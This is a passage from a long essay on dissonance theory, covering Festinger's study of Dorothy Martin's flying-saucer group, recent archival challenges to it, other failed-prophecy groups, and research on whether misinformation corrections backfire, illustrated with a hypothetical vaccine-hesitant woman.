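Martin received her messages through automatic writing, in which a spirit supposedly moves the writer's hand. Her closest followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The group, known as the Seekers, met at Martin's house and at the Laugheads' home in East Lansing, Michigan. Some members left jobs, neglected their studies or gave away belongings. According to Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, the group made one brief attempt to attract followers in August and September, then avoided publicity.

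On the night of December 20, the believers removed all the metal from their clothes and waited for a visitor who would take them to a saucer at midnight. Nobody came, and they sat for hours, mostly in silence. Martin began to cry. Shortly before five in the morning, she received a message that the little group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. That day the Seekers telephoned the newspapers themselves. On Christmas Eve they sang carols outside and again waited for the saucers, watched by about 200 spectators. When a reporter asked Laughead whether the crowd had scared the spacemen away, he suggested they had wanted to see how a mob would react before doing anything. Chicago magazine reprinted the exchange from the book.

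Festinger and his colleagues argued that the believers began seeking publicity to reduce their dissonance. The believers could not take back what they had given up, and they could not claim that Chicago had flooded. But they could add consonant cognitions by winning converts, as Dana did when she found new supporters and her dissonance fell from 0.375 to 0.30.

The psychologists did not expect this of everyone. *A man with a conviction is a hard man to change* (2016), a blog post that reproduces the book's opening pages, gives their five conditions for belief to intensify after *disconfirmation*, meaning evidence that it is wrong:

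1. The person holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what they do.
2. They have taken some important action for its sake that is difficult to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough, and concerned enough with the real world, for events to refute it clearly.
4. Those events happen, and the person recognizes that they have.
5. The person has the support of other believers.

The first two conditions make the belief hard to give up, and the next two put heavy pressure on the person to give it up anyway. Social support then decides the outcome. Festinger and his colleagues thought that an isolated believer would probably yield, while a member of a committed group would keep the belief and try to persuade outsiders. Dana has conviction and friends who agree with her, but she could still get the shot, and none of her beliefs predicts an event on a particular day.

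In the psychologists' account, the members with the most conviction and the most contact with other believers held on to their beliefs best, and several people with less of either drifted away. That fits the fifth condition, but it can't isolate the effect of contact, because the people who had less of it were often less committed to begin with. Of 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, the psychologists counted only eight as heavily committed and 18 as hardly members at all. Yet a year later, in his book on dissonance, Festinger wrote that a group of 25 to 30 people had "believed completely" in Martin's messages.

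### What the archive documents

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with UFO magazines of the period and with Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box of the researchers' notes. He concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors knew it. His documents support some parts of that conclusion much better than others.

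The evidence on early recruiting is strong. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that apparently none of the more than fifty editors and publishers who received Laughead's first announcement had printed it. But *Roundhouse*, a UFO magazine, printed it in September 1954 and a sequel in October. The first letter also announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. As early as April, Martin was writing down messages in which aliens told her to look for followers, and one in May told her to "spread the news". Lillian Laughead's assignment was to send copies of the messages to flying saucer clubs, and Charles's was to organize publicity.

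Kelly also quotes notes from the last days before the predicted flood. On December 18, Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had "led to a great deal of proselytizing", or seeking converts. Notes from the next day describe Martin handing callers over to "lieutenants" because she had too many to handle herself. These notes are less damaging to the book than they look, because the believers had already waited in vain for a saucer on December 17. Festinger and his colleagues treated that as a smaller disconfirmation and expected recruiting to follow it.

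Kelly objects that the researchers moved the line between the quiet period and the recruiting period to suit their theory. He compares how the book treats two visitors. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, which the book presents as part of the quiet period. On December 18, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for more than an hour and a half, which the book presents as vigorous recruiting. In any case, the magazine letters and the messages from the spring came well before any saucer had failed to arrive.

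The researchers also took an active part in the group. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a figure of spiritual importance. In early December, Riecken wrote that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message. Liz Williams, a paid observer, told the Laugheads about an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and she later faked automatic writing for another member. Martin took the arrival of Williams and a second observer as independent confirmation that her own messages were true. The observers were thus giving members consonant cognitions while studying their dissonance.

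Riecken's part in the crucial night is the most striking. When Martin offered a first explanation for the missing saucer, Riecken called it "pretty dense" and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he himself had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt, a speech that later served as excellent evidence of dissonance. Riecken went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened at once and started writing the message that the flood had been called off.

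An observer who joined the group on Christmas Day reported seeing no leadership and no real recruiting. The group scattered within weeks. Martin told the editor of the *Saucerian*, in an article published in 1955, that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". The book, published the following year, described her faith and the Laugheads' as "firm, unshaken and lasting".

### What Kelly infers

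The notes establish the order of events that night, but not Kelly's claim that Riecken drove Martin to produce the message. She had already tried one explanation before he walked out, and she might well have found a better one without him. Kelly also writes in his abstract that Riecken admitted having "precipitated" the climactic events of the study, but in the note Kelly quotes, Riecken wrote only that he had precipitated "quite a scene" inside the house.

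Kelly's claim that Martin recanted is also open to question. Two years after the failed date, Martin told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm, but she still claimed to hear from extraterrestrials. In the *Saucerian* article, Laughead explained the failure away by suggesting that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which abandons the flying saucer but keeps the idea that something important happened.

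For later years, Kelly relies mostly on the absence of statements supporting the 1954 prophecy. Martin spent the rest of her life as a channeller called Sister Thedra, and the 24 volumes of her teachings that her followers published contain no defense of it. Kelly found no sign that the Laugheads promoted it either, though he found no record that they formally gave it up. This is good evidence that Martin and the Laugheads stopped recruiting for the prophecy, but weaker evidence about what they privately believed, since people rarely publicize their most embarrassing mistakes.

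How much this matters depends on which belief Festinger's theory was about. Kelly counts only belief in the flood and in the message that cancelled it, and argues that Festinger and his colleagues applied the same standard to historical sects. The historian Aaron Gulyas thinks this is too narrow. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, he points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the flood did not come. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) similarly objects that scholars have reduced the thesis to whether believers recruit others.

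The reasons for the break-up are also disputed. Festinger and his colleagues blamed outside pressure, because Martin fled Illinois under threat of commitment to a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting accusations of insanity and a custody case. Kelly thinks members simply stopped believing. Both explanations could be true, and we can't separate them with only one group. The researchers and their observers also made up about a third of the membership, as The Debrief notes, so we can't tell from the Seekers what such a group would have done alone.

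### Other groups with failed dates

Later researchers found other groups to study, and the table summarizes what happened to them.

| Group and prediction | Belief afterwards | Recruiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Millerites: Christ returns in 1843 or 1844 | Most kept faith in the second coming, though fewer accepted each new date | One well-documented group turned to comforting fellow believers |
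| Pentecostal church: nuclear war, around 1960 | Held firm | No increase |
| Universal Link: a visible "revelation" by Christmas 1967 | Members decided it had happened invisibly | No noticeable increase |
| Jehovah's Witnesses: several dates, including 1975 | The organization survived | Fell |
| Baha'i sect in Montana: nuclear war on April 29, 1980 | Weakened | Fell |

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the Pentecostal study in 1962. About 135 people entered fallout shelters, and 103 stayed underground for 42 days until their prophet, "Mrs. Shepard", told them to come out. When they met at their church a few hours later, she asked whether they had had victory, and they shouted that they had. Members then reread her recorded prophecies, decided that none had predicted an immediate attack, and concluded that God had been testing them. The presence of reporters gave them a chance to spread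 the word, but they made no special effort to do so. Kelly lists this as a case in which neither conviction nor recruiting followed, but others who describe the study say that members kept their conviction.

Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins set out to repeat Festinger's study with the Montana sect in *When The Bombs Drop* (1983). The sect's leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, had predicted that the bombs would fall at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980. Unlike Festinger, the researchers had the leader's permission to attend. They found that the sect met all five conditions. Members had run up large bills building shelters, and some had moved nearly 2,000 miles to be near Jensen. They were also a close community with few outside friends.

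At 5:55 the people in the main shelter kept working. Many left quietly during the evening, and a large group ate at a restaurant without anyone mentioning the bombs. Some members took months to admit how badly the day had shaken them. Balch and colleagues blame the social situation more than individual psychology. The believers were in separate shelters across four states, so for days they had no shared explanation.

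This is the clearest evidence against the five conditions, though Jensen's followers had been enthusiastic recruiters for years, so there was less room for an increase than in a secretive group. That could explain why recruiting didn't rise, but not why recruiting and conviction both fell. The sect carried on, and by 1995 Jensen had set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters.

Kelly cites two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, one by Joseph Zygmunt in 1970 and one by Richard Singelenberg in 1989, which looked at Dutch Witnesses after 1975. Both found that failed predictions hurt recruiting.

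### How often groups survive

In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), the religion scholar J. Gordon Melton argues that failed prophecies rarely destroy religious groups, because few groups are built around one prediction. Members also share a worldview, rituals and friendships, and a missed date threatens only part of that. Melton wanted to discard the thesis about recruiting entirely. Forty years before Kelly, he noted that Martin's group had sought press attention before the flood was due.

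In his view, groups usually recover in two ways. Members come together to comfort each other, and they *spiritualize* the prophecy, deciding that it came true on a level nobody can see. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would bear a holy child called Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy, but no child came, and she died soon afterwards. Her follower George Turner explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, which satisfied many believers. Turner lost his credibility when his next prediction, that Shiloh would return in 1820, also failed, and believers turned to a rival who said the wait would last indefinitely.

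In 1999 Lorne Dawson reviewed more cases and also concluded that many groups survive failed prophecies. He cautioned against relying on the case of Dorothy Martin's group, partly because so many of its members were researchers.

Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that these reviews suffer from *survivorship bias*. Groups that last are easier to find and study than groups that vanish, so they are overrepresented among known cases. Suppose 100 groups like Dana's group chat each make a prediction that fails. Eighty break up within a year and 20 carry on. Researchers hear about 18 of the survivors, which still have members to interview, but only 8 of the others. They would find that 18 of the 26 groups survived, or 69%, when the true figure is 20%.

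Kelly also thinks the reviewers misread some of the cases they reviewed. By his count, two of the five groups that Melton treated as survivors fell apart immediately, a third lost many members, and the fate of a fourth can't be verified. One group that Dawson counted as a survivor was already defunct, according to Dawson's own source. Kelly argues that even among the published cases, the most common outcome is that the group ceases to exist.

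He found that groups which drew their predictions from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on one person's revelations. This fits Festinger's idea of resistance to change. A Millerite who gave up the date could go on trusting the Bible, along with millions of other people, but a follower who doubted Martin's messages had little else to rely on except the wider UFO scene, to which Martin and the Laugheads returned.

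However, a group can survive even if many of its members stop believing. A sect that loses half its members may seem to have kept its faith because the remaining members all still believe. To learn whether being proved wrong intensifies people's beliefs, researchers would have to question the same individuals before and after the event, including those who leave the group.

### The defence and Batson's experiment

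Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones answered the revived criticism in March 2026, in a *Psychology Today* post that QOSHE republished. They argue that the theory never predicted that people always intensify a disproved belief or that the effect lasts forever, so the break-up of Martin's group does not refute it. They also say that the 1956 study was only a starting point and that the main evidence comes from later experiments.

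The first point is fair to the theory but less fair to the book, which described "lasting" faith. If the five conditions predict when belief intensifies, the Montana sect's belief should have grown stronger, but it weakened. Defenders could add a sixth condition, such as the presence of a leader with an explanation, but they would then have to test it on new groups.

Their main experimental support for intensification is the 1975 Batson study that Mandelbaum also relied on, in which Christians who accepted a fake report about Jesus ended up with stronger faith. *Rational processing or rationalization?* (2012), a blog post that takes its title from Batson's paper, adds that the participants were 50 high school girls, all active in the youth programme of one Presbyterian church in New Jersey. Batson argued that the more people publicly proclaim a conviction, the less free they become to revise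 it.

Batson studied only fifty girls, and the key result rests on the even smaller group who both believed in Jesus's divinity and accepted the report. He did not randomly assign girls to accept it, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, they may have been more eager to please the adults in the room, which could also have led them to give more devout answers. They might also have answered more strongly to stand up for their church, without any change in belief. A better test would randomly give people more or less convincing versions of the report and check whether the more convincing version strengthened their faith.

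Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also cite research on other responses to disconfirmation, including dwelling on an opponent's wrongdoing. These studies may support the idea that disconfirmation is uncomfortable, but they also add to the list of responses that already makes forecasting hard. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a recent commentary, is more sceptical. It groups the failed prophecies with the disappointing multilab replication and with research on military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people also fail to value a group more because it made them suffer.

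### QAnon and measles

QAnon is an American conspiracy movement that grew out of anonymous posts by someone calling himself Q. His followers believed that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers and would have its members arrested. Many expected the arrests before Joe Biden could take office on January 20, 2021. Biden took office on schedule, and no arrests followed.

The psychologist Stuart Vyse applied the five conditions to the movement a few weeks later. He judged that the first four held and that the outcome depended on social support, which was easy to find online even though Q had stopped posting. Many followers may not have met the second condition, however, because they had done little more than read and share posts. Those who had broken with their families or joined the attack on the US Capitol did meet it, and on Festinger's account they should have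 kept their beliefs most firmly.

Some followers publicly gave up that day. Others chose March 4 as the new date for Trump's return, because presidents used to take office on that day. They dropped that date too when it passed. Zygmunt had already described this response, in which groups admit they got the date wrong and go back to waiting. Using posts to estimate how many followers responded in each way would repeat the mistake Kelly describes, because people who lose interest stop posting. Twitter had also removed tens of thousands of QAnon accounts that January, so some followers disappeared from view without changing their minds.

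In early 2025, measles spread through a community in Gaines County, Texas, where many parents had refused the vaccine, and two unvaccinated children died in the outbreak. The parents of the first child told Children's Health Defense, an organization that campaigns against vaccines, that they would still advise other families not to have the shot. Festinger would have expected this of parents who cannot undo their decision. But the organization has a strong interest in publicizing parents who have not changed their minds, and one family's words don't show what their neighbours concluded.

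The third condition is also missing. Parents who refuse the vaccine mainly because they think it is dangerous have made no prediction that an outbreak could refute. A death from measles is strong evidence that the disease can kill, but it is not direct evidence about whether the vaccine causes harm. These parents also had other children who caught measles and recovered, which made it easier to see the disease as usually mild. Vaccination records from before and after the outbreak would show whether parents in the county changed their behaviour, but a frightened parent might accept the shot while still distrusting it.

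### Which beliefs people give up

In nearly all these cases, believers gave up the specific prediction first. Martin's followers stopped expecting a flood, the Millerites abandoned one date after another, and QAnon followers gave up their prediction for January 20. Beliefs that no event could refute, such as those about contact with aliens, the second coming or a secret ring of criminals, lasted much longer. Festinger's notion of resistance to change predicts this pattern, because anyone can directly check a dated prediction and little else depends on it, whereas the wider belief is hard to check and supports many others.

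The same pattern follows from ordinary inference without any discomfort. Suppose Dana is 70% sure that the vaccine causes infertility. A woman in the group chat announces that births in their town will halve next year because so many women have had the shot. Dana thinks there is a 60% chance of this if the vaccine is harmful and no chance if it is harmless. Births stay the same. The starting probability that the vaccine was harmful but the woman exaggerated was 0.70 × 0.40, or 0.28, and the starting probability that it was harmless was 0.30. Dana's belief in the harm therefore falls to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.30), or about 0.48.

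If the woman names a second year and Dana gives that prediction the same chance of coming true as the first, another failure lowers Dana's belief to about 0.27. Repeated failures would gradually eliminate the belief, as they did among the Millerites. If Dana had given the first prediction only a 20% chance, its failure would have lowered her belief only to 0.65.

If a survey found that believers had replaced a specific date with a vaguer prediction, either dissonance or inference could explain the change. Only a real increase in belief after the failure would favour dissonance, and researchers have seen little sign of one in the groups they have followed. People with a checkable belief mostly seem to abandon the part that failed and keep the rest.

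The vagueness of Dana's belief is therefore part of the problem for her doctor. Before showing her any figures, he could ask what she would expect to see among vaccinated women if she were right, and by when. She might decline to answer, but if she says that most of them will still be childless in three years, she has made a prediction that events could prove false.

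## Whether corrections are rejected, accepted or explained away

People meet corrections far more often than failed prophecies, and accepting a correction usually requires less of them. Dana could respond to her doctor's correction in at least three ways. She could become surer that the vaccine causes infertility, a *backfire effect*, or she could become less sure. She could also accept that the vaccine does not affect fertility but still refuse it for a new reason, such as that the disease is too mild to worry about. In that case, her belief about the fact would change, but the attitude it supported would not.

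### The original backfire experiments

The idea that corrections backfire comes mostly from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), in which undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest read mock news articles. In autumn 2005, 130 students read about a speech by President George W. Bush that could suggest Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. A random group also read about an official US report that found neither stockpiles of such weapons nor an active programme to make them. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that Iraq had the weapons but hid or destroyed them just before the troops arrived.

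Nyhan and Reifler expected the effect to depend on students' politics, so they fitted this equation to the answers:

agreement = β₀ + β₁ × correction + β₂ × ideology + β₃ × correction × ideology + β₄ × knowledge

Correction is 1 for students who read the correction and 0 for the others. Ideology runs from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative), and knowledge is a score on a five-question political quiz. The correction therefore changes agreement by β₁ + β₃ × ideology, which is negative if the correction worked and positive if it backfired. It was positive for students to the right of centre.

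The same thing happened in spring 2006 with the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. The table shows the percentage of students who agreed with each claim.

| Claim | Conservatives, no correction | Conservatives, correction | Others, no correction | Others, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons but hid or destroyed them | 32% | 64% | 22% | 13% |
| The tax cuts increased revenue | 36% | 67% | 31% | 28% |

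These differences are large, but the groups were small. The weapons experiment had only 33 conservatives. If about half of them read the correction, the rise from 32% to 64% is a difference of about five students.

The other experiments did not show the effect. Reading that Bush had not banned stem cell research made liberals neither more nor less likely to think that he had. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the weapons experiment in 2006 with a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. It failed only among conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem, and just eight students to the right of centre gave that answer. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) counts two backfires in five experiments and complains that journalists took them to mean that all corrections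 are counterproductive.

Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue against an unwelcome correction so vigorously that they end up with more reasons for their belief than before. In Festinger's terms, these added reasons are consonant cognitions. Distrust of the press alone seemed a poor explanation, because a distrustful reader should ignore the correction rather than become more convinced of the original belief.

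Ordinary inference could also explain the weapons result, because the statement on the 2005 questionnaire was that Iraq had the weapons *and* got rid of them. Suppose a participant, Dana, was 70% sure that Iraq had the weapons and thought that, if so, there was an even chance of its getting rid of them in time. That puts 35% on "had them and got rid of them", 35% on "had them and left them to be found" and 30% on "never had them". When she reads that no weapons turned up, she can rule out the second possibility. Her belief that Iraq had weapons falls from 70% to 54% (35/65), but her belief in the questionnaire's statement rises from 35% to 54%. Her answer would look like backfire even though the correction had made her doubt the weapons more.

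Many students presumably already knew that the troops had found nothing, which would weaken this explanation. It also can't account for the result on tax cuts, where the question was straightforward.

### Attempts to repeat it

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, also political scientists, designed a much larger project, expecting to find which topics provoked backfire. They showed more than 10,000 people misleading statements by politicians from both parties, on 52 topics, and gave some of the participants corrections. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a statistically significant improvement on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, and did not backfire on any topic.

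An early version of the project, with 8,100 people and 36 topics, found a backfire effect on only one topic, weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Wood told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that the effect appeared with a "convoluted survey item" and disappeared with a simpler one. This is consistent with the question's wording having caused the effect.

People may rarely argue hard enough against a correction for it to backfire. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Flynn and Li interpret Wood and Porter's results as support for the idea that most people avoid the mental effort of disputing a correction.

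Other researchers have looked for the backfire effect under conditions that should favour it. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, and found no sign that contrary information strengthened people's views. The Logic of Science's blog post *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) lists 15 papers that failed to find the effect, including some direct replication attempts.

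Unreliable measurement could explain why the backfire effect appears inconsistently. If Dana rates her belief in a false claim 4 out of 10 today and 6 in three weeks, she may just be answering inconsistently, but a researcher who had corrected her in between would record a backfire. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, using 21 false claims and two samples, of 388 and 532 people. Some participants read corrections and the others did not, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

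None of the 21 claims backfired more often among people who had read a correction than among those who had not. The claims that seemed to backfire most were the ones people rated least consistently even without a correction (reliability and backfire correlated at −0.61 and −0.73). In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and two colleagues found that single-question measures accounted for 81% of reported backfires but only half of the measures examined.

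Backfire had no clear relationship with how important people thought a claim was or how strongly they believed it at the start. This fits poorly with a dissonance explanation, since Festinger expected conflict over important matters to produce more discomfort. However, the analysis compared claims rather than people, so it can't show whether someone like Dana, with an unusually large personal stake in one claim, is more likely to become surer of it after a correction.

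One experiment provides contrary evidence, but it concerns attitudes in general. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro describe a study by Bail and colleagues in which people followed a Twitter account that posted political views opposed to their own. After six weeks, conservatives had become more conservative. Liberals had become slightly more liberal, but that change could have been due to chance. Reading a stream of opposing opinions differs from learning that one claim is false, and may feel more like an attack.

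### Whether repeating a claim strengthens it

A correction could also backfire without any defensiveness if repeating the false claim strengthened belief in it, as Zhou and Shen fear. The best evidence for this came from a 2017 study by Pluviano and colleagues, in which a list of vaccine myths and facts seemed to increase belief in the myths a week later. They split 120 participants among four groups.

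In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) repeated the study with 380 people in the UK. Some read ten myths, each followed by the relevant fact. Others read only the myths, labelled as myths. This format should have been the most likely to backfire, because it gave readers little else to remember. Other groups saw a diagram of the risks, photographs of sick children, or health care advice unrelated to vaccines.

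No group had stronger misconceptions afterwards than the people who read the unrelated advice. Reading the myths with facts immediately reduced worries about side effects and belief in a link between vaccines and autism. A week later, the benefit was no longer clear once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They also found no backfire among the third of participants whose doubts about vaccines were strongest and most central to their identity.

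The same study shows how easily chance variation can be mistaken for backfire. Among people who read the unrelated advice, 20% scored higher for misconceptions immediately afterwards than at the start, although nobody had corrected them. Among those who read the myths with facts, 5% did.

In Pluviano's study, the photographs increased doubts about vaccines, perhaps because the pictures alarmed people and they misattributed their alarm to the vaccine, which would work against the doctor. Ecker and colleagues tried to repeat the result and failed, so there may be no effect to explain.

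Corrections do not seem to backfire among people who have never heard the claim. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people, using obscure claims. The first experiment showed a small backfire, but the three combined gave substantial evidence against one.

Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, found a possible exception. They gave 1,156 people news reports that denied a cause nobody had suggested. In one, a football club's chairman announced that a player's absence from a match was not due to a failed drug test. This did not make readers suspect drugs more, either immediately or after a week. But when the researchers chose stories in which readers would distrust the denial, the results were mixed, and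 some corrections may have backfired. Ordinary inference can explain such a backfire, because an unprompted denial from someone with a motive to lie is a reason for suspicion. Dana's view that companies publicize reassuring studies when they have something to hide would rest on the same inference.

The rarity of backfire does not refute Festinger's theory, because people can relieve dissonance without becoming surer of a belief. Mandelbaum's case against Bayesian accounts relied on people becoming surer of a belief after accepting evidence against it, so the rarity of backfire weakens that case.

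### What makes a correction work

Several meta-analyses, summarized in *Debunking health myths on the internet* (Kessler and Bachmann, 2022), found that corrections usually reduce false beliefs without eliminating them. They also found that corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had already heard it several times, or when the correction arrived late. Real misinformation is harder to correct than stories invented for an experiment. Nyhan adds that corrections have smaller effects on real political claims, and that published studies may exaggerate how well corrections work because successful experiments are easier to publish.

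All of this applies to Dana. Her friends have repeated the claim for months, she trusts them, and her doctor's correction came long after the article.

In the meta-analyses, corrections also worked better when they replaced the false explanation with a coherent, detailed one, as the arson evidence did in the warehouse experiments. That may be why presenting vaccine myths with facts worked better than presenting the myths alone. There is less evidence for the common advice to explain why the false claim spread. Connor Desai and Reimers found that such explanations added nothing to a plain correction.

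*Would I lie to you?*, a study of political misinformation, notes that corrections often look more effective when researchers measure belief by asking people to rate a claim directly than when they ask questions that require inference.

### Why misperceptions last

False beliefs die out more slowly than they should if corrections generally help. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still thought US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan now attributes such persistence mainly to what happens before and after a correction.

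Most people who believe a false article never see a correction. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. If 1,000 people believed the article that persuaded Dana and 3% of them saw a correction, 970 would go on believing the article even if the correction convinced everyone who saw it.

A correction's effect on the people who see it often fades, as it did in the month-long study of belief regression. Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011 to answer the false claim that he was born outside the United States. Belief that he was born in the United States rose immediately but had returned to its old level by 2012. Meanwhile, politicians and media outlets may keep repeating a claim that suits their side. Nyhan thinks this constant repetition matters more than any resistance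 to the correction.

Most people who say they believe prominent false claims seem to be sincere, rather than pretending in order to support their party. Partisans disagree less when researchers pay them for correct answers, but for the most prominent claims payment makes only a modest difference.

Nyhan's explanation leaves a smaller role for dissonance. Someone who never sees a correction has no conflict to resolve, and someone who forgets one may not feel any. Discomfort could still affect which sources people choose to follow. Messages from politicians also work partly by tying a claim to a group, which by Efstratiou and De Cristofaro's account would make the claim more comfortable to hold.

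### Accepting the fact and keeping the attitude

Some people accept a correction but limit what they conclude from it. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro cite Gillespie's list of ways people protect an identity from unwelcome information, which includes *limiting* it. A person who cannot deny that a member of her own group did something wrong might call it an isolated incident, though she would not excuse an opponent so easily.

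Nyhan cites research by Martin Bisgaard and others in which people accepted a fact but assigned responsibility for it in a way that suited their politics. One of Bisgaard's papers concerns views of the economy during a crisis. A government's supporter might agree that unemployment has risen but blame foreign banks, while an opponent blames the finance minister. Similarly, most Americans now accept that extreme weather is becoming more common but still disagree about whether human activity is the main cause.

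Gaines and colleagues followed students' beliefs during the Iraq war, and treated "no weapons turned up" as the fact and "Iraq hid or moved them" as an interpretation of it. Nyhan and Reifler classified that interpretation as a misperception because the evidence contradicted it. A student who says that Iraq hid the weapons has therefore accepted the correction and explained it away by Gaines and colleagues' definition, but has rejected it by Nyhan and Reifler's.

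The clearest experiments used statements by Donald Trump. In November 2015, when he was one of 14 candidates for the Republican nomination, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues showed 1,776 Americans four false and four true statements he had made (*Processing political misinformation*, 2017). One of the false statements was that vaccines cause autism. Republicans who supported Trump believed the statements more when they knew he had made them, and Democrats believed them less. The researchers then explained which statements were true and which were false.

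Trump's supporters came to believe the false statements less but were just as willing to vote for him. In a later experiment by Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood, correcting Trump's claims about crime also made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever candidate they supported.

The experiment had corrected four statements and confirmed four others, so his supporters may have cared whether he told the truth but had no strong reason to revise their opinion of his honesty. Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018), in *Does truth matter to voters?*, therefore varied the balance. They showed 370 Australians statements by one of the country's two main party leaders, Bill Shorten or Malcolm Turnbull. Everyone saw four false statements and either four true ones or one. Support for the leader fell only when corrections outnumbered confirmations, and people on the left and right responded similarly.

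Ordinary inference predicts this pattern. Suppose Dana is 80% sure that the woman who wrote the infertility article is honest. She expects 60% of an honest writer's checked statements to be true, and 40% of a dishonest writer's. Each true statement then multiplies the odds of honesty by 1.5, and each false one divides them by 1.5. If four statements turn out to be true and four false, the effects cancel out and Dana stays 80% sure. If four are false and only one is true, her odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, and her confidence falls to 54%.

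The Australian results also weaken the idea that people always protect a politician they favour. These results may not apply to the United States, where party loyalties could be stronger, and the supporters in the American experiment never saw the unbalanced version.

### Telling dissonance from inference

Festinger's idea of resistance to change fits cases where people give up a minor fact to protect an important attitude, as believers did when they gave up the date of a failed prophecy. Aird and colleagues propose a similar rule, the *attitude-protection hypothesis*, in which people reject a correction for defensive reasons only if accepting it would force them to change a strong attitude.

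Two studies they describe fit the rule. In one, readers learned that police no longer suspected Aboriginal Australians of a particular robbery. Prejudiced readers accepted this as readily as the others, presumably because they could go on believing that Aboriginal people committed most robberies. In the other, political loyalties made little difference when a correction concerned one politician's alleged misconduct, but a significant difference when it concerned the claim that a whole party was more prone to misconduct. By the same rule, Dana should find it easier to accept that the vaccine did not harm a particular woman in the article than that it harms nobody.

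But ordinary inference also predicts all of this. A single robbery is weak evidence about crime in general, so a reader who accepts the correction has no reason to change his wider view. If a voter supports Trump because of his position on immigration, she still has that reason after learning that he was wrong about autism. Even shifting the blame can be reasonable. In Gershman's model, someone who is confident that a government is competent should partly suspect an outside cause when the economic news is bad.

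An investigator could separate the two explanations by checking whether losing one reason for an attitude makes people surer of another, unrelated reason. Suppose Dana also thinks that the disease is mild. Learning that the vaccine does not cause infertility gives her no evidence about how serious the disease is. If she becomes surer that it is mild, she has probably looked for a new justification.

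The investigator would have to ask about her other reasons beforehand. Otherwise Dana might mention the mild disease for the first time after the correction, although she had thought so all along. A random half of the participants should receive no correction, to show how much such answers drift on their own. It also matters which beliefs the investigator chooses:

| Dana's other belief | If she is only inferring | If she is reducing dissonance |
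|---|---|---|
| The disease is mild | No change | Rises |
| The vaccine causes migraines, as the same article said | Falls, because the article now looks unreliable | Holds steady or rises |
| Something else caused the infertility in the article | Rises | May rise |

The last row would be a poor test because ordinary inference could also explain the result. When an event has two competing explanations, ruling one out is a good reason to think the other more likely, just as ruling out weapons left in plain sight made hidden ones more likely. The first row is the best test. If the change is also larger among people who have already refused the shot, and smaller when they can blame their discomfort on the clinic's lighting, ordinary inference will explain little of the pattern.

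Wood and Porter found that corrections improved people's knowledge without changing the policies they favoured, and Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson found that correcting vaccine myths did not make people more willing to vaccinate. The existing studies do not show why. Participants may already have had other reasons for their positions, or may have found new ones after the correction. The change in their beliefs may also have been too small to affect their policy preferences or willingness to vaccinate.

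### Who delivers the correction

The evidence that corrections work better when they come from inside a person's group is weaker than one might expect if people resist corrections to protect that group. In a second experiment, Swire and colleagues attributed their explanations of Trump's statements to Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan source, and the source made relatively little difference. People's opinion of the person who had made the original claim mattered more. Nyhan and Reifler attributed their 2006 articles to either the *New York Times* or Fox News, which did not change how well the corrections worked. They wondered whether a different title at the top of the page was too subtle a change.

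In a study with more encouraging results on credibility, Kessler and Bachmann gave a representative sample of 700 German internet users articles refuting health myths, with a scan, a diagram, a photograph of an expert or no picture. The type of picture made no difference, but readers who found an article more credible changed their minds more. The readers rated credibility themselves, though, so people who already doubted a myth could have found its refutation more credible for that reason.

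Being trustworthy may matter more than being an expert. Swire and colleagues cite research in which how well corrections worked depended more on whether people thought the source was willing to tell the truth than on whether they thought it was able to. Dana already knows that her doctor is qualified, but she may doubt that he would tell her about a problem with a vaccine he gives to patients every day.

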